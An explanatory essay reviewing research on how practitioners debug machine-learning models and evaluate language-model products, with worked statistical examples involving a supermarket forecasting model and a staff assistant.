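Experience affected where people looked for bugs. The most experienced participants began with the model's structure, its training settings and simple statistics about the data. "Looking at the images is the last step," one said. Less experienced participants went to the data first, largely because they knew more about it. The researchers found that the experts were faster and more effective overall. However, the planted faults were in the content of the photographs, which the experts would usually have checked last.

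Only three participants described testing a hypothesis separately before acting on it. One suspected that the model identified kitchens by their white surfaces and proposed covering everything in the picture that wasn't white. If the model then became more confident that the picture showed a kitchen, that would support the suspicion.

Most of the others would have made a correction and checked whether the model improved, which is an unreliable way to identify a cause. Suppose a developer adds 500 photographs of kitchens that aren't white, retrains the model, and sees accuracy on kitchens rise from 80 to 84 percent. The white kitchens in the old photographs may have been the problem, but 500 more kitchens of any colour might have helped just as much, and two training runs on the same data can also give different results. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would have to retrain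 again with 500 typical kitchens, whereas covering part of a photograph takes minutes.

The participants hardly used the tools researchers had built for this work. None mentioned the specialised debugging systems in the research literature, such as one that offers tentative explanations for each wrong classification. They did mention TensorBoard, a common program for plotting a model's progress during training, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

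Balayn and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of awareness, and no course had taught any of the participants a method for handling failures. Awareness may not be enough, though. When the researchers showed experienced participants an unfamiliar kind of explanation, only half could think of a use for it.

### From single surprises to patterns

*What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) treats data scientists' efforts to understand a model as sensemaking, the process of collecting scattered information and organising it into an explanation. It adapts the idea from a 2005 account of how analysts work. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) lists the framework's four phases as surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the first phase as collecting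 examples and the model's outputs, which is presumably when the surprise occurs.

A schema here is a way of grouping the examples. Suppose a developer notices that the room model has called a kitchen a dining room. The developer collects more of the model's mistakes and sorts them into groups, such as dark photographs, open-plan rooms and kitchens with stools. The last group suggests the hypothesis that the model associates stools with dining rooms. To assess it, the developer could run the model on new photographs of kitchens with and without stools, or edit the stools out of a photograph and run the model on it again.

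This account adds the grouping phase to the standard debugging steps. When a file loads twice, one line in a log may be enough to suggest the cause. But developers usually have to compare a model's mistakes with one another, because a single misclassified kitchen could have dozens of explanations.

Grouping is also the reason engineers routinely look at slices. Suppose 5 percent of the photographs that users send were taken at night, and the model's accuracy on these falls from 95 to 75 percent. If its accuracy on all the others stays at 95 percent, its overall accuracy is

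0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 75% = 94%.

People who take photographs at night now get a wrong answer one time in four instead of one time in 20, but this 20-point drop in accuracy has lowered the overall score by only one point.

A one-point fall in accuracy is also hard to distinguish from chance. If the team labels 1,000 random photographs, it should expect 50 errors before the change and 60 after it. But a model whose accuracy was still 95 percent would make 60 or more errors in about 9 percent of such samples. The change is much easier to detect among the 50 night photographs in the sample. The team should expect two or three errors among them before the change and 12 or 13 after it, and an unchanged model would make 12 or more errors in fewer than one in 10,000 samples.

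A developer who examines many slices will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose the model is 95 percent accurate on every kind of photograph, and a developer looks through 200 slices of 50 photographs each. About eight of those slices will contain six or more errors, an accuracy of 88 percent or less. The developer might think of a plausible explanation for each, involving stools or lighting. A developer should therefore test a hypothesis on new examples, not the ones that prompted it.

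To try out their framework, Cabrera and colleagues built AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that work with images and text. Ten data scientists used it to choose between image-captioning models while thinking aloud. The researchers report that the tool's workflow matched the participants' thinking and helped them discover and check various model behaviours.

This shows that data scientists can work through the phases productively. It is weaker evidence that they do so unaided, because the researchers had designed the tool around the framework. *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* supports this caution, because what its participants noticed depended partly on what their interface let them do. In that study, 60 people each used one of three interfaces to look for gender bias in an image-captioning model. Those who could mask parts of an image tested particular visual cues, while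 those who could filter captions found broader differences in the language used for men and women.

### Do explanation tools find the cause?

Many tools are meant to shorten this work by explaining a model's outputs directly. Many use feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to a particular output. A saliency map does this for the parts of an image. SHAP, a popular software package, bases its scores on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward fairly among players.

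Suppose the supermarket's model forecasts 40 bottles with no specific information about the day, 50 given only that the day will be hot, 60 given only that last week's sales were high, and 80 given both. Adding the heat first raises the forecast by 10 bottles (50 − 40), and adding it second raises the forecast by 20 (80 − 60), so the heat's score is the average, 15. High sales add 20 or 30, for a score of 25. The scores add up to 40, the full difference between the forecasts of 40 and 80. With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could be added.

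These scores describe how a model used its inputs, not whether the inputs were right. If the high sales figures came from the duplicated table, SHAP could correctly give them a large score, and the engineer would still have to find the duplicate load.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether such tools helped data scientists notice problems. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five of the participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which calculates its prediction by adding up a separate function of each input:

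score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + …

Because each function depends on only one input, a chart can show exactly how the model uses it.

The researchers had built six common difficulties into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. Teams sometimes fill in missing values this way, and here it made the predictions jump at age 38. Four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. Only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three different names. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today.

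On average, participants found 2.5 of the six difficulties, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Another trusted SHAP partly because it was publicly available.

The confidence ratings are evidence that the tools were persuasive, but they don't measure how well participants diagnosed problems, and participants found few of the planted ones. Every participant had a tool, so the study can't show whether they would have found more or fewer without one.

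Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real explanations, and the rest saw manipulated ones in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. People who saw the manipulated explanations had less confidence in the model, as they should have, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable, and the model about as ready for deployment, as the other group did.

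About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to deploy. One who favoured deployment after seeing manipulated SHAP charts wrote that the charts "help you infer reasonable things about the model". Others relied on intuition or on the model's accuracy, which was about 90 percent and unaffected by the manipulation. Somebody who ignored the charts would have given the same rating in either group, and no group went without explanations. The survey therefore shows that nonsensical explanations often failed to stop people from favouring deployment, but not that the explanations persuaded them.

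People who used the additive model answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the task less demanding. People need to read a chart correctly to find a fault with it, but the participant who saw the jump at 38 had read that chart correctly and still accepted it.

Data scientists with more experience were less likely to be misled by manipulated explanations, so training might help. *From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this training would have to continue throughout a career. The researchers studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Although their tasks differed, the practitioners had nearly the same difficulties, including framing a question about a model and investigating it with colleagues who followed different practices. After showing early designs to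 seven practitioners, the researchers concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching as they worked.

That study concerned how people learn and adopt these tools, but adoption is a poor measure of whether a tool is correct. A team might adopt one because its charts are easy to show to managers. Most participants in the room-model study, for instance, used saliency maps to communicate a model's performance to others. A chart can be useful for communication and still fail to reveal a fault.

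### Changing the model to test an explanation

An attribution score can suggest that part of a model matters, but a developer can test this more directly by changing that part and watching the output. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) studies one way to do this, called activation steering. An activation is how strongly part of a neural network responds to an input.

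They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A second network separated CLIP's internal activity into components, some of which corresponded to recognisable ideas such as "woman" or written text. The tool ranked these components by their contribution to the output and gave the user a slider for each. If a component's original activation is a and the slider is set to m, the new activation is

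a′ = a(1 + m).

Setting m to −1 switches the component off, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles it.

Eight researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering, investigated two known failures of CLIP. The model classified objects by words written over the picture, and it predicted a lower-status job when a woman replaced a man in the image. Participants first saw only the attributions and could then use the sliders.

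Seven of the eight participants recognised the written-word problem, and six identified the component responsible. All eight recognised the gender bias, and seven identified the component responsible. All eight corrected the predictions in both tasks, averaging about two attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. One participant suppressed the components that responded to text and then strengthened those for bananas. The model's probability for "zebra" fell from 72 to 11 percent, and that for "banana" rose to 80 percent.

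The sliders seem to have changed the participants' reasons for trusting an explanation. With attributions alone, two expressed strong trust because the explanations looked plausible and consistent. After using the sliders, six based their trust on how the model had responded. This is a better reason, since switching off a component tests whether it affects that output. Five participants also pointed out, unprompted, that the test had limits.

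Someone can correct a failure without understanding it. One participant fixed the written-word error after four attempts without recognising that the words were the problem. Seven of the eight mainly switched off suspicious components until the answer changed, and only one understood how the slider worked.

Correcting the answer for one image also doesn't repair the model. Switching off the "woman" component might change a wrong answer of "nurse" to "doctor" for one picture, but it might also make a correct answer of "nurse" wrong for another. To learn how CLIP came to associate women with certain jobs, developers would have to study the training data.

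Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that these were easy cases. Participants saw the correct label, and both failures had visible clues. Since everyone succeeded, the results can't show how much steering helps with a harder problem. All participants also completed the attribution phase first, so practice may explain part of the change in their reasoning.

In a stronger test, researchers would plant a less visible fault and randomly assign developers to use either attributions alone or both attributions and steering. They could then count how many developers in each group identified the fault, and check the developers' repairs on new images.

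### How much has practice changed?

*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) suggests that many of the older difficulties remain. Zohra and Johnson had so far interviewed four academic researchers with practical experience of maintaining neural networks, one of whom had also worked in industry. Four academics cannot represent the field, but several of their comments match what Balayn and colleagues heard from practitioners two years earlier.

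The interviewees had tools that recorded training progress and displayed errors, but these were better for detecting problems than for explaining them. Some relied on print statements, which make a program display its intermediate values, and on small trial runs. One had written scripts that saved the details of every failure in a table. The interviewees complained that courses taught people to build models with clean data but not to find out what had gone wrong when the data was messy.

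One of the four described correcting a model before finding out why it failed. The model was poor at recognising names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group, so the developer found more data containing such names and retrained it. This was a sensible repair, since too few examples was a plausible cause. But if accuracy on those names had improved only slightly, the developer would not have known whether the model needed still more examples or whether the code that prepared the text was damaging certain letters. Checking a few of the failed names as they entered the model would have taken much less time than retraining.

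The clearest change is that developers now use AI assistants. One of Zohra and Johnson's interviewees preferred to ask ChatGPT for debugging code and then refine it. In *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning*, seven of the nine participants turned to AI tools when they could not explain a problem from logs and outputs, although five still used print statements.

These assistants could make it easier to test hypotheses, the step that most participants in the room-model study skipped. A developer can now ask for a script that removes the stools from 200 kitchen photographs and runs the model on both versions. None of these studies measured whether developers test more of their hypotheses as a result.

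Developers also ask AI assistants what caused a problem, but the answer may sound right and still be wrong. Four of the nine participants in the 2026 interviews used their knowledge of the subject to judge whether explanations from AI tools or websites were plausible. This will catch some bad answers, but people also accepted the jump at age 38 because it seemed plausible. One developer whom Li and Coblenz observed found AI useful for explaining unfamiliar code, but its fixes did not work and the developer wrote one by hand. Asking for the script is safer than asking for the cause, because the developer can open a few of the edited photographs and see whether the stools are gone.

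## Who decides whether a surprising result is a fault?

People can know why a model produced an output and still disagree about whether it is a failure. Suppose the supermarket's model regularly forecasts slightly more bottled water than the stores sell, because its developers set it to treat an empty shelf as a worse mistake than a leftover pallet. A sales manager may be content with this, while the manager who pays for storage reports it as a failure. Both read the forecasts correctly but want different things from the model.

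In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) describe how people settled such disagreements at a company they call DeepNetwork, a multi-billion-dollar American e-commerce and media business that owns more than 100 smaller firms. Passi worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, and the fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

Passi and Jackson name four tensions. Performance figures convinced some people but not others. Results could match or contradict intuition. Colleagues disagreed about whether the data were credible, and some models were too complex for anyone to explain. Neither of the two projects they describe in detail had reached regular use, so the arguments were about whether to rely on a model at all.

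### A model that predicted cancellations

One of DeepNetwork's firms, which sells online customer-management services, wanted to know which customers were likely to cancel. Two data scientists each built a model. The team judged them by the share of flagged customers who really did cancel, which it called accuracy but which most textbooks call precision:

precision = flagged customers who cancelled / all flagged customers.

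One model scored about 20 percent and the other about 30. A business analyst who had hoped for 80 or 90 percent said those expectations were "shattered", and the director of data science was disappointed too.

The scores did not improve, but the data scientists came to view the models more favorably. They argued that people cancel for reasons no dataset contains, such as an order from a boss, and that a few correct predictions were better than none. They also stopped labelling customers as likely or unlikely to cancel and ranked them by probability instead. The director said this would "deemphasize the 30%".

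Precision was a poor test of what the firm needed, although switching measures after seeing the result looks like changing the standard to fit it. The firm's chief technology officer cared more about recall, the share of cancelling customers that a model catches. The officer imagined contacting 2,700 customers a month, including all 500 who might cancel, and called that outcome "gold". Recall would then be 100 percent, but precision would be only 500 / 2,700, or about 19 percent. The officer could therefore have been delighted with a precision score that the analyst saw as a failure, provided the model missed almost none of the customers who would cancel.

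The data scientists had configured the models to avoid flagging customers who would stay, which usually means missing more of the customers who leave. The technology officer would have counted each miss as a serious error, while the data scientists might have accepted some misses to avoid wasting staff time.

In June the team presented its results to two of the firm's analysts, with a list of the inputs that most influenced the predictions, including how much a customer used the service and whether the customer had enabled email. The director asked whether the list matched the analysts' "gut feeling", and one replied, "Definitely!" The analysts called the results useful, although people mentioned performance figures only once in the hour-long meeting and nobody looked at an individual customer's account.

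One analyst then asked why an input that the firm considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager suggested that the firm might already be acting on it, so it no longer predicted cancellations. This can happen if, for example, staff phone every customer who stops logging in and persuade them to stay, so that the drop in logins looks unimportant. But a bug in the table that supplies the input could also lower its ranking. The team could have checked the table, or trained a model on older data to see whether the input had once ranked higher. The people in the meeting seem to have accepted the explanation without either check.

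If every match confirms a model and every mismatch is a discovery, no result can count against it. The match was weak evidence anyway, because even a faulty model will often pick up the most obvious influences. Suppose half of all such models have a serious bug, and that the list matches the analysts' expectations for 90 percent of sound models and 60 percent of faulty ones. After a match, the chance that the model is sound is

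(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

The analysts' approval would have raised it by only ten percentage points.

People also have less reason to look for errors when they get the result they expect. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in a coding test for job applicants. Applicants who made a simple mistake got either an expected or an unexpected result. Those who got the unexpected result were almost 20 percent more likely to detect the mistake. Bugs that produce welcome results are therefore more likely to go unnoticed.

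The analysts did agree to pilot the list to see whether it reduced cancellations, which was a much better test than gut feeling. Business staff can even reject a model because it agrees with their intuition. In another DeepNetwork project, they judged a model a failure because its results entirely matched what they already knew.

### Whose expectation is wrong?

DeepNetwork also owned a firm that referred car buyers with poor credit to lenders. A data scientist working on a model for the firm noticed that more than 50,000 loan applicants earned over $5,000 a month. The data scientist thought that people with such salaries should not need the loans, so the figures might be "noise" that needed fixing. The director said, "Don't fix anything, please!" The company's chief technology officer added that these applicants might have debts or have filed for bankruptcy.

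The managers knew something about borrowers that the data scientist did not, and deleting the records could have removed thousands of real applicants. But their explanation did not rule out errors, such as people entering a yearly salary as a monthly one. The team could have checked for this by comparing a few dozen records with payslips. Both managers outranked the data scientist, and they treated the concern as a false alarm.

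Business staff could also reject a model. The same data scientist later tried to predict whether an applicant's credit score was above 500, and reached 76 percent accuracy only after deleting applicants who scored from 476 to 525, the hardest to classify. The loan firm's staff disliked the figures, could not find out how the model reached its answers, and did not trust it enough even for a pilot.

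Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found similar disagreements when they interviewed 22 people at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They distinguish model builders, "breakers" (people who look for problems, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors) and consumers, who use the results. Much of the work of understanding a model consisted of comparing the ideas that people in these roles had about how it behaved and should behave. When a model's output conflicted with a person's judgment, builders relied partly on their own sense of the correct answer to decide which was wrong.

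One consultant tried to learn each client's "superstition" early on. Most of these beliefs turned out to be true, but some were folk wisdom. The consultant also found that a model's strongest inputs were usually "rather banal" and that anything new tended to appear around fifth or sixth place. This is another reason not to be impressed when the top inputs look familiar. A chief technology officer looked at how far a model's forecast was from a human's, arguing that human forecasters are often wrong but rarely by orders of magnitude, whereas a model lacks information about how large demand could reasonably be.

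The head of machine learning at an internet company turned expectations into rules that a model had to obey. One such rule is that better grades should never lower an applicant's score. If x and x′ describe two applicants who are identical except that x′ has higher grades, the model f must satisfy

f(x′) ≥ f(x).

A team can train the model with and without the rule and compare the accuracy. If accuracy hardly changes, the team can keep the rule and satisfy the expectation. If accuracy falls sharply with the rule, either the expectation is wrong or the data have a problem. The interviewee said that tools for finding out which were still poor.

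People's interests also affect which outputs they question. Bank sales staff want to grant more loans, and one interviewee said they were often keener than the customers to know why a model had refused one. Their complaints may be justified, but a bank that listened only to its sales staff would hear very little about loans the model should have refused.

Hong and colleagues mostly heard the builders' side, because 17 of their 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Passi and Jackson observed both data scientists and business staff, but the business staff were reluctant to criticise the data scientists in front of Passi, who was also a data scientist. Some politely suggested other explanations, such as "maybe the problem is on our side".

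### Choosing which failures to fix

A team may agree on which results are failures but lack the time to fix them all. In *ANGLER*, Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 practitioners at Apple about how they chose which failures to fix. The practitioners first wanted to know whether a failure was a one-off or systematic, so they collected similar cases into a "challenge set" and ran the model on them. One practitioner showed an image-recognition app to other people and found that it put pictures containing hands into the same class, often wrongly. Deciding which cases are similar can be difficult. Another practitioner found that the length of a person's beard seemed to matter, but the dataset recorded only whether there was a beard.

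The practitioners then considered how many users a failure affected, how often it happened and how bad it was, for instance whether the output was offensive. One manager wanted to focus on the users with the worst experience.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose a translation model drops the exclamation mark from 10,000 messages a month and gives the wrong dose of a medicine in 50. A team that ranks errors by frequency would fix the punctuation first, but a team that also weighs severity would fix the doses first if it considered one wrong dose more than 200 times as bad as one missing exclamation mark. The team can't get that ratio from records of how people use the product.

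Robertson and colleagues built Angler to help machine-translation teams with such choices. The tool collects sentences that break simple rules, such as an English sentence whose numbers do not reappear in the Spanish translation. It also groups sentences on topics that users often translate but the training data cover poorly. Seven Apple staff, three engineers and four people from areas such as design and product management, tried it on an English–Spanish model. The researchers asked them to imagine they could send 2,000 sentences to professional translators for checking.

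None of the seven participants knew enough Spanish to judge most of the translations, so they were ranking suspected failures. They started with automatic scores, then read the sentences and found that some groups contained a lot of spam. In some of the number mismatches, the model had correctly changed the format of a date, so these were not failures. One participant had not known the model could do this. Participants preferred to save the translators for complex problems, since engineers could fix simple patterns themselves.

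Participants disagreed about how to treat sexually explicit messages, and better measurements of translation quality would not settle the disagreement. One participant would have put small-business owners first because that fitted the company's values. Another argued that if people were translating explicit content, it deserved the same treatment as anything else.

Most participants declined to say how many of the 2,000 sentences they would assign to each group, partly because they lacked time to examine every group and partly because they wanted more information. The study therefore shows what people consider when they rank failures, but not how they would divide a real budget or whether they would find the worst failures. The failures a team ranks last stay in the product, and teams that build on language models also release products with known problems.

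### Forgotten expectations

An output is unexpected only relative to what somebody expected, and teams often have no record of that. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners about the assumptions behind their models. Most examined an assumption only after something surprised them. One technical lead said that when a model's results were better than anyone had anticipated, the team would look at the most influential inputs, suspect data leakage and ask business staff whether something was wrong with one of those inputs. This is sensible, but a false assumption that leads to ordinary-looking results would not get the same scrutiny.

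A machine-learning scientist said the team did not have time to check everything and treated empty data as empty. At the supermarket, an empty sales field could mean that nobody bought water, that the store was closed or that a till failed to report. Suppose a developer decided two years ago to count all these fields as zero, and one store's forecasts are now too low. Without a record of that decision, the planner and the engineer could argue for days about whether the model is at fault.

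Even people who wrote their assumptions down lost track of them. One technical lead rewrote each assumption until it was short and clear, but said, "I would forget what I had in mind". Practitioners rarely updated these records after acting on an assumption. What they wrote also depended on their jobs, and colleagues did not always read it. One data scientist treated the safety reports that accompany language models as "terms and conditions".

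*Inside Out* (2025) proposes turning analysts' assumptions into validation checks. The supermarket's developer could have written a check that raises an alert whenever an open store has an empty sales field. The check would still work after the developer left, and would show what the developer had assumed. Mothilal and colleagues also recommend that practitioners record what each assumption is meant to achieve. "Count empty fields as zero, because closed stores sell nothing" is more useful than the instruction alone, because a reader can tell when the reason no longer holds.

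A written prediction would also have helped in the June meeting. If the analysts had listed their own top ten inputs before seeing the model's list, everyone could have counted the matches.

### Can powerful people explain failures away?

If people have to negotiate what counts as a failure, the most powerful may be able to excuse their own failures. Companies' public responses give some grounds for this worry. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of responsibility after AI harms, describes blame-shifting after a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than advertised. After other incidents that they could hardly deny, companies promised to learn but did not say what they had learned or would change. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to real incidents, has a category for "Avoidance & Denial"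 that includes deliberately waiting to acknowledge a known problem.

Employees who notice a problem may lack the authority to make others act on it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) found that ethics staff at technology companies had to rely on personal influence, often at some risk to themselves, because their employers put product metrics first. In the survey behind *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 25 percent of respondents did not feel empowered to intervene when they noticed ethical problems in their employer's software. Most surprising outputs are not ethical problems, but an employee who reports that a model fails one group of customers may have to persuade managers with the same priorities.

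The usual view is that no neutral specification exists to replace negotiation over what counts as a fault. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) points out that people may disagree about whether a single prediction is correct, as some hospital managers do about the labels used to test medical models. Someone must also decide which errors to tolerate, and how many. In *Making data science systems work* (2020), Passi and Sengers found that people on a corporate project negotiated both what a system should do and how to assess whether it worked.

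Some negotiation over what counts as a fault is unavoidable, but some errors should not be negotiable. If a translation turns $1,100 into $100, or a sales file loads more than once, a manager who explains it away is excusing a failure.

When a decision requires judgement, it matters whether people choose the standard before or after they see the results. DeepNetwork's data scientists played down precision after the models scored badly on it. Their reasons may have been good, but a team could find equally good reasons to excuse a useless model.

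The director did say that a pilot could show a model to be a failure, and that this would be acceptable. That would mean little unless the company defined failure in advance. For example, it could contact a random 500 of the 1,000 customers ranked most likely to cancel, and agree beforehand to end the project unless that group had at least a fifth fewer cancellations than the other 500. If 150 of the other 500 cancelled, the contacted group would need 120 or fewer cancellations, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

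A standard chosen in advance can still favour the people who chose it. In Passi and Jackson's account of the loan project, data scientists, analysts and managers argue over the data and the model. No loan applicants take part, although a wrong prediction could make it harder for them to buy a car.

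## What changes when the product is built on a language model?

Suppose the supermarket chain also gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about pay, leave and safety rules. The chain rents a large language model, which can write text on almost any subject, instead of training its own, and sends it each question over the internet. The chain's developers write a prompt instructing the model to answer politely and only from the staff handbook. They also use retrieval, in which a search program finds the handbook passages that best match the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can also use tools, such as a program that looks up an employee's remaining leave.

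The assistant gives a baker the false answer that unused leave carries over to next year. The search may have returned last year's handbook, or the model may have received the right page and not used it. The developers can't retrain the rented model or switch off parts of it to see what happens, but they can change the prompt, the retrieval, the tools and a few settings, or rent a different model.

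Teams commonly build products on language models they did not train. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systems in live or pilot use between April and November 2025. Fourteen used a language model as supplied, with no further training, and 17 relied on closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect. Teams said further training took a lot of work, which they would have to repeat whenever the underlying model changed.

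The assistant may also answer the same question differently each time. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a candidate has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Say the model is about to answer the baker, with "no" at 80 percent and "yes" at 20. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "no" rises to

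0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%,

but about one baker in 17 still gets the wrong answer. A lower temperature makes the likeliest answer more frequent whether or not it is right, so it would have made matters worse if "yes" had started at 80 percent.

The provider can also change the model when the team has changed nothing. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build AI agents for software engineering, and surveyed 80 more. Interviewees described provider updates that made a whole system better or worse overnight, which the researchers call "change nothing, change everything". Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken their prompts and tests.

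### How teams judge the answers

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), asking how they evaluate products like the staff assistant. The participants included researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, at organisations with fewer than five people to more than 500. Their products included a system that summarised clinical conversations, a voice interface for cars and a creative-writing assistant. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, so they probably reached people who already cared about evaluation. The researchers sorted what participants described into ten practices.

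| Practice | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Turning impressions into explicit criteria | 14 |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Vibe checks | 12 |
| Turning one-off methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Persuading the organisation to support evaluation | 10 |
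| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |

In a vibe check, a person tries some prompts and judges the answers by feel. One participant called these checks "irreplaceable", but only three could explain with any clarity what they did. The most methodical, the designer of the creative-writing assistant, ran much the same prompt for different fictional characters, judged whether each line sounded like a real person speaking, and entered marks in a huge spreadsheet. The designer still said the result was "based on vibes".

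Others used vibe checks to decide what to test more carefully. A data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement first tried prompts by hand, then generated many more answers with different models and settings for users to rate. A researcher at an educational company wrote down what was wrong with outputs they disliked and turned the list into criteria.

Automated tests were less satisfactory. One software engineer described general benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for their product, and no participant reported running a full benchmark suite on a live system. Several, including that engineer, did use public results to narrow down which model to rent. This is sensible, but the supermarket can't tell from a model's score on exam questions whether its search program will find the page about leave.

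User feedback was the most common practice, but a thumbs-down does not show what went wrong. A participant who worked on legal research pointed out that legal answers can fail in several specific ways. Teams learned more by watching users, which sometimes showed that the developers' expectations were wrong. In one session, a voice interface did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done what they wanted.

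Large companies have similar difficulties. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and received 332 survey responses, of which 182 concerned language models. One interviewee said the hardest question had been "What is a bug?", which had caused many arguments. Another complained that engineers expected to pass every test, when 63 failures on a benchmark might only reflect the limits of the system.

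In the survey, 76.6 percent of respondents reported manual effort in evaluation. Van der Maden and colleagues cite this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, which would be a much stronger finding. The survey's response rate was below 3 percent, so its percentages may not hold even for Microsoft.

About half the respondents had used a language model to grade another model's answers, and only 3.3 percent had tried it and not found it useful. Yet 65.6 percent agreed that evaluations using language models were unreliable and often needed several attempts to tell a real problem from a random one. These answers are compatible because several teams used the automatic grade as a first pass and had a person check it. To check outputs such as formulas, some teams used ordinary code that accepted a range of correct answers, which is cheaper and more consistent than using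 a model.

Microsoft's developers also had little information to debug with, because privacy rules often stopped them from reading customers' conversations and a bad answer doesn't generate an error report. About a quarter of respondents had tried using a model to review the conversations and report only an assessment. A daily chart of these assessments can show when answers got worse, but developers still have to find the cause.

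### The results-actionability gap

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap.

One problem is that a test result may be too vague to act on. A team tested a chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team had not noticed this and accepted that it needed fixing. But they could not tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the persona described in the prompt, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

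The other cause is that even a precise score may not show which component is at fault. One data scientist said a problem might come from "the combination of these six things" rather than from the language model, and that finding the cause could require a whole new set of tests. Another participant said a score of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to improve without knowing what had caused it.

A team can end up with a number it cannot use, as an example from a company that makes case-management software shows. A researcher there held a meeting to decide what the team should evaluate and found that people were "talking about completely different things". The designers, product managers and technical staff meant the user's experience, while the AI engineers meant something else. They eventually chose groundedness, which is whether the answer is supported by the documents a customer has supplied.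 The product managers could understand it, and it was the option people rejected least.

The researcher then asked what the team would do if groundedness came out at 0.5. The developers did not want to answer, and the best reply was "we'll monitor for trends". When the researcher asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. The researcher concluded that the team was collecting data with no plan for using it, and might ignore the results if it didn't like them.

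This team lacked both a diagnosis and a decision. The supermarket could get the diagnosis by reading individual answers. Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions and the automatic grader marks 50 answers as ungrounded. A developer reads those 50 alongside the passages the search returned. In 30 cases the search had found the wrong passage, in 15 the model had the right passage but added something that wasn't in it, and in five the grader was wrong. Improving the search could correct up to 30 answers and improving the prompt up to 15, so the team should improve the search first. The developer can check whether a better search would correct these answers by pasting the right passage into the prompt and asking each question again several times.

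The exercise would also reveal a weakness in the score. If the search returned last year's handbook and the model repeated it accurately, the baker's answer would count as fully grounded even though it was wrong.

Somebody with authority still has to decide whether 0.5 is good enough, preferably by setting a threshold before seeing the score. For example, the chain might agree to stop the assistant from answering questions about pay if fewer than 95 of 100 such answers are correct.

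Van der Maden and colleagues contrast this with older machine learning, where a drift alarm might lead straight to retraining. The contrast seems too sharp, because engineers interviewed in 2021 and 2022 also struggled to trace failures through tangled pipelines, and retraining often did not help. But a team that rents its model has fewer ways to investigate and has to allow for chance whenever it repeats a test.

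The researchers recommend planning the evaluation along with the product. For each component, a team would write down the most likely failure, how it would detect that failure, and what it could adjust. They also advise teams to record what they observe and to change one thing at a time. These suggestions are based on teams that seemed to be coping better, not on a trial. Changing one thing at a time makes results easier to interpret, but it can miss a repair that needs two changes together. Five settings with two options each allow 32 combinations, and single changes to the current version would test only five of the other 31.

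### How many runs are enough?

Say the assistant gives the wrong answer about leave in 2 percent of runs. A developer who reads the baker's complaint and asks the same question will almost certainly get the right answer, and may conclude that the baker misread it. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95 percent, 0.98ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so

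n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

The developer therefore needs 149 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault once.

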